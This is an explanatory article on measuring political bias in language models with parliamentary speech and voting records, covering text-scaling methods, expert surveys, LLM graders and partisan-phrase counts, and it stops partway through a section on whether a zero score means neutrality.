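# Using Legislative Speech Records to Measure Political Bias in Language Models

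## What parliaments record and what political bias in a model could mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People ask these models about politics, and since about 2023 researchers have tried to find out whether the answers favour some parties over others. Some of this work uses legislative records, which are the speeches, motions and votes that a parliament publishes with the name and party of each speaker or voter. Researchers have used records from the US Congress, the European Parliament and the national parliaments of the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. In these legislatures, parties publicly take sides on thousands of questions, and political scientists have spent decades working out where those parties stand.

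### What a legislative record holds

A legislative record consists mostly of speeches, and the rest is decisions. Transcripts give the words of each speech, usually with the date and the speaker's role, and sometimes with notes of applause and interruptions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, describe a motion as a formal proposal in which a member asks the government to act or states a view on a topic. A typical motion opens with a preamble and several recitals that give the reasons for it, and closes with operative clauses that propose an action. In a roll-call vote on a motion, the parliament records how each member or party voted.

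Turning votes into data takes some judgement. Chen and colleagues coded a vote in favour as 1 and a vote against as −1, with 0 for abstentions in Spain. Because the Spanish records list votes member by member, the researchers reduced more than 270,000 individual votes to the majority position of each party. Two Dutch parties, GroenLinks and PvdA, merged during the period, and the researchers gave the merged party a 0 wherever the two had voted differently. Another Dutch party, NSC, did not exist at the start of the period, so they gave it the earlier votes of its leader, Pieter Omtzigt.

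The main multi-country collection of speeches is ParlaMint. Erjavec, Kopp and colleagues released version 5.0 in July 2025. It covers 29 European countries and autonomous regions and holds about 8.07 million speeches and 1.23 billion words, mostly from 2015 to mid-2022. It includes Catalonia, Galicia and the Basque Country but not Germany, Switzerland or the European Parliament. Each speech is labeled with the speaker's name, gender and party, and the party data include government or opposition status and expert ratings of party positions. *ParlaMint II* (2025), the project's journal article, reports about 24,000 speakers. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) describes a derived dataset that adds topic and sentiment labels to 8 million speeches from 28 of the parliaments. ParlaMint has no voting records, so researchers who need them have to collect them from the parliaments' own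 websites, as Chen and colleagues did.

The standard collection for the European Parliament is EuroParl, which covers 1996 to 2011 and 21 languages according to CLARIN, a European research infrastructure for language data. Its makers wanted matched sentences for translation software, which helps explain two limits that Lerner and Yvon (2025) point out in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*. EuroParl pairs only two languages at a time and has incomplete information about speakers. Their new version, 21-EuroParl, covers only 2009 to 2011 but has 72,234 sentences that each appear in all 21 languages, along with the speaker's national party and European party group. EuroParl is also used to train language models. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) lists it among the sources for a multilingual model, so a model may have been trained on the same speeches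 used to test it.

### How party positions become known

A party label helps only if someone knows where the party stands, and votes are one source of that information. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 1,221 floor votes by 1,327 members of the US Congress since 2007 and applied ideology scaling, a family of methods that estimate political positions from votes or words. The resulting map places members who vote alike close together, and Democrats and Republicans hardly overlap on its main dimension. But votes also reflect bargains. A party in a coalition may vote against a proposal it likes because its partners dislike it.

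A party has more freedom over what it says in its manifesto than in parliament. The Manifesto corpus contains election programmes from many countries, split into sentences. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) uses it alongside ParlaMint.

Researchers can also ask political scientists where parties stand. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), which began in 1999, these experts place each party's leadership on numerical scales, and the average of their answers becomes the party's score. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the latest wave covers 279 parties in 31 countries, with answers from 609 experts.

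Work on language models mostly uses two of the CHES scales. The economic left-right scale covers redistribution and the role of the state in the economy. GAL-TAN covers social and cultural questions such as immigration and civil liberties, and runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Both scales are needed to describe European parties. Rovny and colleagues describe Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht as a far-left party with far-right positions on culture. Radical right parties also differ on economics, with France's Rassemblement National taking vaguely centre-left positions and Spain's Vox well to the right. On a single left-right scale, the Wagenknecht party could average out near the middle, which would describe it poorly, and the same can happen to a language model.

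Expert scores are still opinions, and experts in different countries may interpret the same scale differently, although *A Global Scale of Economic Left–Right Party Positions* (2026) found that these differences were small.

### Three meanings of political bias

The word "bias" implies a distance from some neutral point. Aldahoul and colleagues note that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" because nobody has defined political neutrality well. Researchers who do use the term mean at least three different things by it.

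Researchers most often use "political bias" to mean the positions a model takes. They give the model a set of motions, have it answer "for" or "against" on each, and calculate its agreement rate with a given party, which is the share of motions on which the model and the party give the same answer. If a model backs nearly every motion to raise fuel taxes and rejects nearly every motion to cut asylum places, its positions are probably close to a green party's.

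Bias can also appear in a reply's wording. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) lists four ways in which a reply can favour a side: it can ignore trade-offs, use loaded contrasts or hedge only one side's claims, leave out one side's facts, or pass moral judgement beyond the evidence. For example, a summary of a dispute over environmental rules might say that campaigners "showed" things while manufacturers "alleged" them. The model has taken no explicit position, but its verbs make the campaigners seem more credible. Legislative speech is useful here because it contains partisan phrases, which one party's legislators use much more often than the other's.

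Equal treatment, a separate matter, means that a model gives the same quality of help whichever party or viewpoint the task involves. A model fails at this if, for example, it translates a social democrat's speech fluently and a nationalist's clumsily. Lerner and Yvon's 2025 comparison of European Parliament translations found that the large parties of both the left and the right were translated better than outsider parties.

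A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The clearest example involves two versions of the same model. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on example instructions and on people's preferences between answers turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers questions in a chat.

Aldahoul and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. On the 2024 questions, the base version scored near voters who identify with neither party. The tuned version scored 1.6 points further towards the Democratic end, close to strong Democrats. In 2026, Lerner and Yvon tested the same two versions for equal treatment of parties, using manifestos in ten languages. They measured perplexity, which is high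 when a model assigns a text low probability, and related quantities, and ranked five party families from 0 (least predictable) to 4 (most predictable). Equal treatment would give every family an average rank of 2.0. Nationalist parties averaged 0.4 and social democrats 3.3 with the base version, compared with 0.6 and 3.1 with the tuned version.

The base model comes close to passing a test of positions and clearly fails a test of equal treatment. Tuning changed its positions but barely changed the gap between parties. The comparison is rough because one test uses American survey questions and the other uses European manifestos. And on the 2022 edition of the survey, the base model already leaned Democratic. Still, it would be hard to describe this model with a single bias score.

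### Why researchers turned from questionnaires to parliaments

Early studies gave models questionnaires that people fill in online. The best known is the Political Compass Test, in which respondents rate how far they agree with 62 statements. Their answers are converted into an economic and a social score, each between −10 and +10. According to Chen and colleagues, voting advice applications, which match voters with parties before an election, typically have 20 to 65 statements.

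With so few items, a single answer can change a score a lot. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the Compass's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. They found that only 18 statements affect the economic score, and that switching from one extreme answer to the other on one of them moves that score by 1.11 points on average. One statement, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, affects neither score.

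Whoever picks the statements for such a test also decides which issues count as political. As far as Debevc and colleagues know, the Political Compass has hardly changed since 2001, so it leaves out newer disputes.

Lerner and Yvon cite three independent studies in which models' answers also depended on the exact wording of the prompt; even the order of "agree" and "disagree" in the question can matter. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models on 300 variations of the Compass, spread over 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is modest on a 20-point scale, and most of the models were still on the libertarian left on average.

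Scores near the centre of the Compass are a worse problem, because a model that answers at random, or always picks the first option, averages zero on both scales once the researcher shuffles the options, and so would a true centrist. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, scored near zero, and its answers pointed left about half the time, as random answers would. Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model from the same family, shows a subtler version of the problem. When Debevc and colleagues told it to answer as a centrist, its answers on economic statements became milder but not much more balanced. The share of "strongly" answers fell from 61 to 21 percent, while the share pointing left fell only from 71 to 64 percent.

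Some researchers have responded by no longer trying to place models politically. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, tests whether a model can correctly identify the positions of German parties and does not assign the model a leaning of its own.

Researchers can also draw test items from legislative records. Chen and colleagues assembled 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian motions and 2,480 Spanish initiatives, including everything from a set period to avoid choosing the issues themselves. They showed models only the operative clauses, because the preamble and recitals often contain persuasive language. Many different politicians wrote the texts, so no single phrasing has much influence on the results. Some selection remains, because parliaments choose what to vote on and opposition parties may table motions to embarrass a government.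 Researchers also still have to write the prompt.

Changing the test material also changes the results, sometimes drastically. Aldahoul and colleagues gave 43 models both kinds of test. When the models played a member of the House of Representatives voting on real bills, they spread across nearly the whole gap between the two parties on the main dimension. All of them landed on the Democratic side when they played a voter answering 46 survey questions from 2022. Some models moved from one end of the group to the other. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative in the congressional test and among the most liberal in the survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE showed the reverse pattern. The two tests also assigned different roles, but survey answers changed fairly little when the researchers dropped the voter role, so the questions are the more likely cause.

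### What a sound benchmark would have to show

Dalerci and colleagues use "construct validity" to mean the degree to which a benchmark measures what its makers claim. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks that found validity low overall. Measuring political bias first requires a valid scale, on which scores shift when the political content of the answers shifts, but not when only the phrasing of the prompt or the order of the options does. It also requires convergent validity, meaning that two tests of the same thing give matching results. GLM 5 Turbo's two placements give reason to doubt that they do.

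Comparing countries also requires cross-national validity, which a benchmark has only to the degree that a score means the same thing in each country. If a model agrees with the main centre-left party on 60 percent of votes in both Oslo and Madrid, it has not necessarily shown the same leaning in both, because the two parliaments vote on different things and the two parties are not the same distance from their rivals.

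Finally, a benchmark needs a defensible neutral point, the score that a model with no political bias would get. Zero on the Political Compass is unsuitable because random answers produce it, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think it matches the average opinion of any present-day public. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that a model can approximate this but never fully reach it.

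Neutrality is easier to define for tests of equal treatment, because equal scores for all parties are an obvious target. Researchers must still assume that the parties' texts were equally hard to begin with. Lerner and Yvon had to match text lengths across parties before they could compare the texts, because longer texts were more predictable per character. For tests of positions, one possible baseline is the middle of the existing parties. A researcher who uses it needs to explain why the parties that happen to sit in a parliament should define what is neutral.

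## Estimating ideology from speeches: what the methods recover in the European Parliament

To judge whether a language model writes like a centre-left politician, researchers need a way to estimate political positions from text. Political scientists developed several methods for parties and legislators long before chatbots existed. These methods produce scores easily, but it is harder to know what the scores measure. Speeches in the European Parliament are a well-studied example of this problem.

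### Wordscores

Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003) introduced Wordscores in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*. The method compares texts of unknown position with a few reference texts, whose positions the researcher already accepts. The researcher picks a dimension, such as economic left-right, and gives each reference text a score on it, usually from an expert survey. Software then uses these scores to estimate the positions of the other texts.

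It first counts how often each word occurs in each reference text, as a share of all the words there. For any one word, it then divides the rate in one reference text by the sum of the rates in all of them. The result is the probability that a person who sees this word is reading that particular text. The word's score is the average of the reference positions, weighted by these probabilities:

S_w = Σ_r P_wr × A_r

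Here A_r is the position of reference text r, and P_wr is the probability of reading text r given word w. A new text's score is the average of its words' scores, with each word counted as often as it appears.

Laver and colleagues illustrate this with the word "choice", which occurs 10 times per 10,000 words in text A, which has a position of −1, and 30 times per 10,000 in text B, which has a position of +1. An occurrence of the word therefore has a 0.25 probability of coming from text A and a 0.75 probability of coming from text B, so the word's score is −0.25 + 0.75 = +0.5. The table adds two invented words and a new text that uses the three words a total of 20 times.

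| Word | Rate in A (−1) | Rate in B (+1) | Word score | Uses in new text | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| choice | 10 | 30 | +0.5 | 6 of 20 | +0.15 |
| solidarity | 40 | 10 | −0.6 | 2 of 20 | −0.06 |
| committee | 20 | 20 | 0 | 12 of 20 | 0 |

The new text scores +0.09. It uses "choice" three times as often as "solidarity", but "committee" pulls its score towards the centre. Without "committee", the text would score +0.225. Real texts consist largely of words like "committee" and "the", so their raw scores cluster near the average of the reference texts.

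Laver and colleagues undo the bunching by stretching the new texts' scores until their standard deviation matches that of the reference texts. If a second new text has a raw score of −0.01, stretching puts the two texts at +1.04 and −0.96, as far apart as A and B. The formula fixes the spread in advance, so whenever only two new texts are scored, they end up exactly this far apart unless their raw scores are identical. A researcher who compared two chatbots this way would find a wide political gap between them even if their raw scores barely differed. Laver and colleagues recommend reporting the raw scores as well.

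They also recommend reference texts that cover the whole dimension, contain many different words and use the same kind of language as the new texts. They advise against using manifestos as references for speeches, because politicians write and speak with different vocabularies. A chatbot's answer, with its bullet points and polite hedges, probably differs from a floor speech more than a manifesto does.

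Bruinsma and Gemenis (2017), in *Validating Wordscores*, tested the method on the programmes that 164 parties in 23 countries issued for European elections, using the 2004 programmes as reference texts and the 2009 programmes as new texts. For the British parties, they read the sentence around every scored word and noted whether it was about European integration. Most of the words used to calculate the integration score had little to do with integration.

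UKIP, a party founded to take Britain out of the EU, had a raw score of 11.5 on a scale that runs to 20, with a confidence interval from 11.2 to 11.8. Stretching moved the score to 9.3 and widened the interval, which then ran from 5.5 to 13. The raw interval is narrow because the formula counts each word as separate evidence, including words that have nothing to do with Europe.

Bruinsma and Gemenis then compared the scores with expert surveys and with the judgements of people who had read the programmes. Ordinary correlation can overstate agreement because it equals 1 even if every party is placed two points too far to the right, as long as the parties are correctly spaced. Bruinsma and Gemenis therefore used the concordance correlation coefficient, which also falls when two sets of scores differ in average or spread. If both sets have a standard deviation of 2 and correlate perfectly, a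 constant shift of 2 points lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.67.

On all four dimensions tested, Wordscores estimates agreed less well with the other sources than those sources agreed with one another. The ordinary correlations were also low. Scores also depended on the software version, as two versions of the same program divided the word counts by different totals, and their left-right scores for the same parties correlated at only 0.55.

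The documents may explain some of this, since the collection includes short pamphlets, one of them 119 words long. In the journal version, Bruinsma and Gemenis (2019) kept only the 117 parties with programmes from both elections and removed common function words, and the scores still correlated poorly with expert placements. They tested manifestos, so the problem could be larger or smaller in speeches. But speeches are usually shorter, and Laver and colleagues found that short texts gave less certain estimates.

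### Wordfish and scaling from votes

Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, did away with reference texts. Their method, Wordfish, treats the number of times a speaker uses a word as a random count from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for how often something happens. The average rate λ for speaker i and word j follows the equation

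log λ_ij = α_i + ψ_j + β_j × θ_i

The speaker effect, α_i, accounts for how much text each speaker produces, so that members who speak more do not look more extreme as a result. The word effect, ψ_j, accounts for how common the word is overall. The speaker's position, θ_i, is what the researcher wants to estimate. The word weight, β_j, gives the strength and direction of the link between position and use of the word, and should be close to zero for a word like "the".

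Suppose the word "sovereignty" has a weight of 0.7, and a speaker at position 0 would use it 5 times. A speaker at +1 who talks just as much would use it about 10 times (5 × e^0.7), and one at −1 about 2.5 times. The software searches for the positions, weights and effects that make the observed counts most likely. Slapin and Proksch demonstrated this method on German parties from 1990 to 2005.

The software finds the single pattern that best accounts for differences in word use. The researcher does not specify the dimension in advance and has to work out afterwards what it represents. If some speakers mostly discuss farming and others mostly discuss defence, the main dimension may run from farming to defence. Its direction is also arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every position and every weight leaves the predictions unchanged.

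Votes avoid part of this problem, because all members answer the same question. The best-known method for votes is NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced in 1985. It gives each legislator one position and each roll-call vote two, one for the outcome if the proposal passes and one if it fails. Legislators will probably choose the outcome closer to them, with some random error. The software finds the positions that best fit all the yes and no votes. A later version, DW-NOMINATE, allows for change over time and has become the standard measure for the US Congress.

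Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, point out that vote-based methods cannot compare people who never vote on the same things, and that a "no" is ambiguous, since a member can reject a bill for going too far or not far enough. A language model also has no voting record until researchers create one by asking it to vote.

Speeches and votes can show different levels of division between parties in the same legislature. Hofmarcher and colleagues analysed 614,613 Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017 with a model related to Wordfish that sorts vocabulary into 25 topics and measures differences in wording within each. In the speeches, the average positions of Democrats and Republicans hardly differed before the 1990s, although the two parties were already voting differently. The gap then grew quickly and peaked around 2010.

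The size of the party gap in senators' speeches correlated over time at 0.77 with the party gap in DW-NOMINATE scores, which are based on votes. This is weaker support than the figure suggests, because both gaps grew over the 18 Congresses compared. The correlation also does not show that individual senators would get similar positions from their speeches and their votes.

### The European Parliament result

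In the European Parliament, national parties sit together in European groups. Members disagree about taxes and welfare, as in national parliaments, but also about how much power the EU should have. In *Position Taking in European Parliament Speeches*, Proksch and Slapin (2010) used word counts to estimate the main dimension of conflict in the Parliament's debates. They then compared the estimated positions with independent measures of the national parties' positions on left-right, European integration and national politics. The estimates matched the parties' positions on European integration more closely than their left-right positions.

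One plausible reason is that the Parliament mostly debates European laws. A member who opposes the transfer of powers to Brussels can object on those grounds in debates about fisheries, banking or almost anything else, and will use much the same words each time. Members probably express left-right disagreements in different words for each subject, which makes those disagreements harder to detect with a method that looks for one pattern across all the debates.

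*Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics* (Nanni, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) later repeated the exercise on two parliamentary terms, 1999–2004 and 2004–2009. The researchers kept speeches first given in English, German, French, Italian or Spanish that had official translations into the other four languages. For each term, they joined all of each national party's speeches into one document, which gave 25 documents averaging 157,000 words for the earlier term and 100,000 for the later one. They used party positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey as the benchmark.

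They also proposed their own method, SemScale. Wordfish treats "company" and "firm" as no more alike than "company" and "sunflower". It can also err on sentences that share most of their words but mean opposite things, such as the claims that migrants commit more crime and that they commit less. SemScale handles synonyms with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

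SemScale averages the embeddings of all the words in each party's speeches, giving more weight to distinctive words, and then measures how similar each pair of parties is. The two least similar parties become the ends of the scale. The algorithm places the other parties between them according to their similarities to one another and to the two ends.

The table shows the correlations with the expert positions, averaged over the five languages.

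| Method | Integration, 1999–2004 | Integration, 2004–2009 | Left-right, 1999–2004 | Left-right, 2004–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordfish | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| SemScale | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

In both parliamentary terms, estimates from both methods correlate more strongly with parties' positions on European integration than with their left-right positions, which agrees with Proksch and Slapin. But the correlations are low. With 25 parties, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 percent level, and only one in the table does. Averaging over five languages helps little because the five versions are translations of the same speeches. Wordfish ordered 55 percent of party pairs correctly on integration, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

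Nanni and colleagues describe the original study's correlation with integration as high, but theirs was weaker. They used a narrower set of speeches and left the text unprocessed, which may explain the difference. Other researchers had already shown that removing punctuation or common words can change Wordfish results, even though it ought to make no political difference.

SemScale's results also call for caution because its two extremes seem to reflect whether a party is in power or in opposition more than its ideology. Nanni and colleagues found that verbs such as "rebuild" and "participate" were most typical of one end, and verbs such as "demand" and "criticize" were most typical of the other. In the journal version, Nanni, Glavaš and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that methods without reference texts can pick up differences in topic instead of ideology.

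Researchers who used a scale built from these speeches to place a chatbot's writing would need to label the ends of the scale carefully. A text in favour of common European rules would score close to the parties that support integration. Those parties include both social democrats and Christian democrats, so the score would be weak evidence of whether the chatbot leans left or right.

### Scaling one debate at a time

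Wordfish has trouble with parliamentary speech because members speak about different topics. An agriculture spokesperson uses different words from a defence spokesperson even if they agree about everything. When a researcher pools a whole term's speeches, differences in topic can easily outweigh political differences.

To keep differences in subject from separating speakers, Lauderdale and Herzog (2014) developed Wordshoal, which first runs Wordfish on each debate separately. Everyone in a debate on milk quotas is talking about milk quotas, so the remaining differences in their wording are more likely to reflect disagreement. This step gives each speaker a position in that debate only.

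They then combine these positions by factor analysis, a statistical method used to find a common pattern behind many measurements. In simplified form, a speaker's position in a debate equals a constant for the debate, plus the debate's weight times the speaker's general position, plus error. A debate that splits members along the usual lines gets a large weight, while one where the differences are specific to that debate gets a weight near zero. A negative weight corrects for a debate that Wordfish scored in the opposite direction.

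Lauderdale and Herzog compare this to roll-call analysis, which also adds up many separate disagreements. But most members vote, whereas only a few speak in any given debate. The method therefore needs enough members who speak in several debates to link the debates, and it needs assumptions about why members choose to speak. If a party lets only its loyal members speak on a divisive bill, it will look more united in the speeches than it is.

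A researcher could have a language model write a contribution to each of many debates and score the model as one more speaker. But the model's style might differ from that of all the politicians, and then the main dimension in each debate could be the difference between human and machine prose, even if the debates are scaled separately.

### Asking a language model to place the text

A more direct approach is to ask a large language model for a text's position. Le Mens and Gallego (2025), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked models to place a single tweet, or a single sentence from a longer text, on a given dimension, then averaged the answers for each politician or document. They did this for US senators, British manifestos and EU policy speeches in ten languages. With the best models, the results correlated above 0.90 with benchmarks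 from expert coders, paid non-experts or roll-call votes.

Le Mens and Gallego's results are far better than the figures from the European Parliament, but the comparison is not fair. Wordfish inferred a dimension without guidance, while Le Mens and Gallego named the dimension in their question. The studies also used different texts and benchmarks. Still, Le Mens and Gallego's approach avoids several problems described above. A language model can treat "more crime" and "less crime" as opposite claims, and it can assign no position to a procedural sentence, which Wordscores would include in its average.

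Outside knowledge from the model's training can also distort its ratings. The training data probably includes a lot about the British Conservatives, including where experts place them. If the model recognises a sentence from their manifesto, its rating may partly reflect the party's reputation. The estimate would still correlate well with expert surveys, perhaps even better, but the researcher would learn less about the text from it.

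In *LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) tested the effect of party names directly. They used language models to repeat an experiment in which human coders had judged statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos, with party names attached at random. Because the names were random, they had to be the cause of any consistent difference in how the same statements were judged. The names had shifted the human coders' judgements only for parties away from the centre, but they shifted some models' judgements for the main centre-left and centre-right parties as well.

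A party name can help a reader understand what a speaker meant. "We need a fair immigration policy" probably means one thing from a green party and another from a nationalist one. But for measuring bias in a chatbot's writing, party names are mostly a nuisance. A neutral summary of a debate has to name the parties that took part, and a rater that reacts to those names may score the summary as slanted.

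Researchers can replace names with placeholders, though a slogan or a leader's favorite phrase may still reveal the party. They can also swap the names and rate the text again, which at least shows how much the names affect the rating.

### When one model judges another

Many researchers now use language models to grade the output of other language models, because human readers are slow and expensive. This method is circular for measuring political bias, because whatever the grader rates as centrist becomes the standard.

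Suppose that on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), a grader treats texts at 4 as the middle and so rates everything one point too high. A chatbot whose texts stand at 4 gets a 5 and wrongly appears neutral, while a chatbot at 6 gets a 7. Both scores are wrong, but the two-point difference between them is correct, so the grader could still be useful for ranking models or checking whether a new version has moved.

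Even the ranking can fail if the grader's error is uneven. The grader might distinguish moderate from radical positions on the left but not on the right, so two chatbots with different right-wing leanings would look the same. Developers also train their models on overlapping collections of web text, and often with similar kinds of human feedback, so a grader may miss a slant that it shares with the chatbot.

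The tuned Llama model's survey answers lean Democratic, which is a reason to check its ratings but doesn't show that they are slanted. The political scientists who fill in expert surveys have political views too, and many can presumably still say where a party stands.

Researchers can check the grader by giving it speeches, with the names removed, by legislators whose positions are known from votes or expert surveys. They then need to examine the errors and their direction for each party. If the grader places nationalists a point too far to the right and social democrats about where the experts put them, any score it gives a chatbot will need correcting or at least a warning.

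A high correlation is not enough for this purpose. Le Mens and Gallego's figure of 0.90 would stay the same if every estimate shifted by the same amount, and such a shift is what makes a biased model look neutral. The concordance coefficient that Bruinsma and Gemenis used is more suitable because it falls when the estimates shift. If both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.95, a shift of 2 points would lower the coefficient to 0.63.

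The benchmarks also have faults. Boratyn, Brzyski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine Learning and Statistical Approaches to Measuring Similarity of Political Parties* that there is no objectively correct measure of party similarity. They therefore compared text-based measures with several others, including expert surveys, voting records and coalition patterns, for Polish parties between 2001 and 2019. A grader that agrees with both votes and experts deserves more trust than one that agrees only with experts, particularly because expert scores are published and may be in its training data. Speeches given after the model's training ended make a better test because the model can't have read them.

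Checking a grader on speeches is not enough, because one that scores politicians accurately may not score chatbot answers accurately. The researcher could also ask people who support different parties to rate a sample of the answers, without telling them which model wrote each one, and compare their ratings with the grader's. If left-wing and right-wing readers give similar ratings that differ from the grader's, the grader is probably wrong. If the readers disagree, their average depends on which readers were chosen, and the researcher has to justify that choice. Alternatively, the researcher could have the chatbot vote on motions and map its votes to expert survey scales. This requires no grader, but it measures the model's choices rather than its prose.

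## Comparing what models write with what legislators say

Chatbots seldom state a party preference, but their wording may still resemble that of one party's politicians. Researchers can test for this by counting how often a model uses partisan phrases from the legislative record. Economists developed this method to study newspapers about 15 years before anyone applied it to language models.

### Partisan phrases in newspapers

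Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured the political slant of American daily newspapers without having people read and rate them. They took the speeches that members of Congress gave in 2005, removed very common words, and reduced the rest to their roots. They then counted how often each speaker and party used each two- or three-word phrase, and looked for phrases that one party used much more often than the other.

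The main example is the federal tax on what people leave when they die. Republicans called it the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Republicans had planned this, and one of their senior staffers described training members to say "death tax" because "estate tax" sounded like something only the wealthy would pay.

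To find such phrases automatically, Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated a chi-squared statistic for each one. It grows as the counts depart from what one would expect if both parties used the phrase at the same rate. For a phrase b, the formula is

χ²_b = (R_b × D_other − D_b × R_other)² / [(R_b + D_b) × (R_b + R_other) × (D_b + D_other) × (R_other + D_other)]

Here R_b is the number of times Republicans used the phrase, and R_other is the number of times they used any other phrase. D_b and D_other are the same counts for Democrats. The textbook version also multiplies the result by the total number of phrases spoken, which is the same for every phrase and so does not change the ranking. The statistic has no sign, so the researcher has to check separately which party used the phrase more.

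Suppose that each party speaks 100,000 phrases, and that Republicans say "border security" 90 times and Democrats 10 times. The top of the fraction is (90 × 99,990 − 10 × 99,910)², or 8,000,000². The bottom is 100 × 100,000 × 100,000 × 199,900. Dividing gives 0.00032, and multiplying that by the 200,000 phrases spoken gives 64. The table adds two more phrases, also with invented counts.

| Phrase | Republican uses | Democratic uses | Chi-squared × 200,000 |
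|---|---|---|---|
| border security | 90 | 10 | 64.0 |
| health care | 800 | 1,000 | 22.4 |
| grazing permits | 9 | 1 | 6.4 |

"Grazing permits" is as lopsided between the parties as "border security", but it ranks below "health care", which Democrats use only 25 percent more than Republicans. This is because the statistic depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of evidence for it. It therefore tends to rank common phrases higher, which is useful because a phrase that reporters never write cannot help to place a newspaper politically.

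Gentzkow and Shapiro counted partisan phrases in 433 newspapers, which together had 74 percent of daily circulation, and left out opinion pieces where they could. The resulting scores were consistent with readers' judgements of the papers' politics, which were available for several large papers.

They write that their index compares newspapers with one another, not with a benchmark of unbiased reporting. They also dropped one more newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, which scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average. A large share of its count came from one phrase, "African American", which strongly predicts liberal views in Congress. In a newspaper with a mainly Black readership, the phrase reflects whom the newspaper covers more than its slant.

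### The test on language models

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) appears to be the first study to apply the method to language models. It tested 20 conversational models tuned to follow instructions, 6 base models, and 2 experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which had extra training on politically slanted text.

The phrases came from the Congressional Record, the official transcript of Congress, for 2010 to 2022. Rozado removed 409 common English words and words that Congress overuses, such as "chairman" and "yielded", then calculated the chi-squared statistic for every two-word phrase. Some highly partisan phrases hardly occur outside Congress. To screen them out, Rozado sampled 5,000 *New York Times* articles from each year and kept only phrases among the 200,000 most frequent in the sample. Rozado also dropped the 100 most frequent, many of them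 generic terms such as "New York". The final list held the 1,000 highest-scoring phrases for each party. Typical phrases were "gun violence" and "minimum wage" for Democrats and "southern border" and "job creators" for Republicans.

Rozado then asked each model to write 810 texts about policy and 4,350 about people. For each of 27 policy topics, such as housing or immigration, Rozado drew 30 prompts at random from a set of templates. One template is a request to discuss how the US could refine its policies on the topic. For each of 290 public figures, including presidents, Supreme Court justices and journalists, Rozado drew 15 prompts, such as a request for the most important facts about the person.

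To compare a model with a party, Rozado used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. Let P_i be the share of phrase i among all the partisan phrases in the model's output, and Q_i its share in the party's speeches. With M_i as the average of the two shares, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i P_i log₂(P_i / M_i) + ½ Σ_i Q_i log₂(Q_i / M_i)

The divergence between two texts is 0 when they use the same phrases in the same proportions and 1 when they have no phrases in common. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means the model writes more like a Democrat.

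Suppose the list has only two phrases, "gun violence" and "southern border." Democrats use the first 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, Republicans do the reverse, and a model uses the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. The model's divergence is 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the model a score of −0.09.

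All 20 conversational models came out closer to the Democrats. The base models leaned the same way but much less. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases, while RightwingGPT leaned towards Republican phrases only slightly.

Rozado also measured the models in three other ways. GPT-4o mini, a language model, rated the policy recommendations of every conversational model as mostly left-leaning. By its ratings, these models also tended to write more positively about left-of-centre public figures than about right-of-centre ones. On three political questionnaires, including the Political Compass, conversational models scored left of centre on average, while base models scored near the centre. The agreement between the four methods lends the findings some support, but the methods are not all independent. The phrase counts and both sets of GPT-4o mini ratings come from the same texts, so an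 odd choice of prompts would affect all three.

Rozado checked the phrase method by applying it to a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. The scores for each outlet's articles, pooled by year, had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings by AllSides, which sorts outlets into five groups from left to right.

### Why zero may not be neutral

A correlation of 0.80 is good evidence that the method can put news outlets in roughly the right order. But adding a constant to every score would leave the correlation unchanged, so the correlation is not evidence that a score of zero means neutral.

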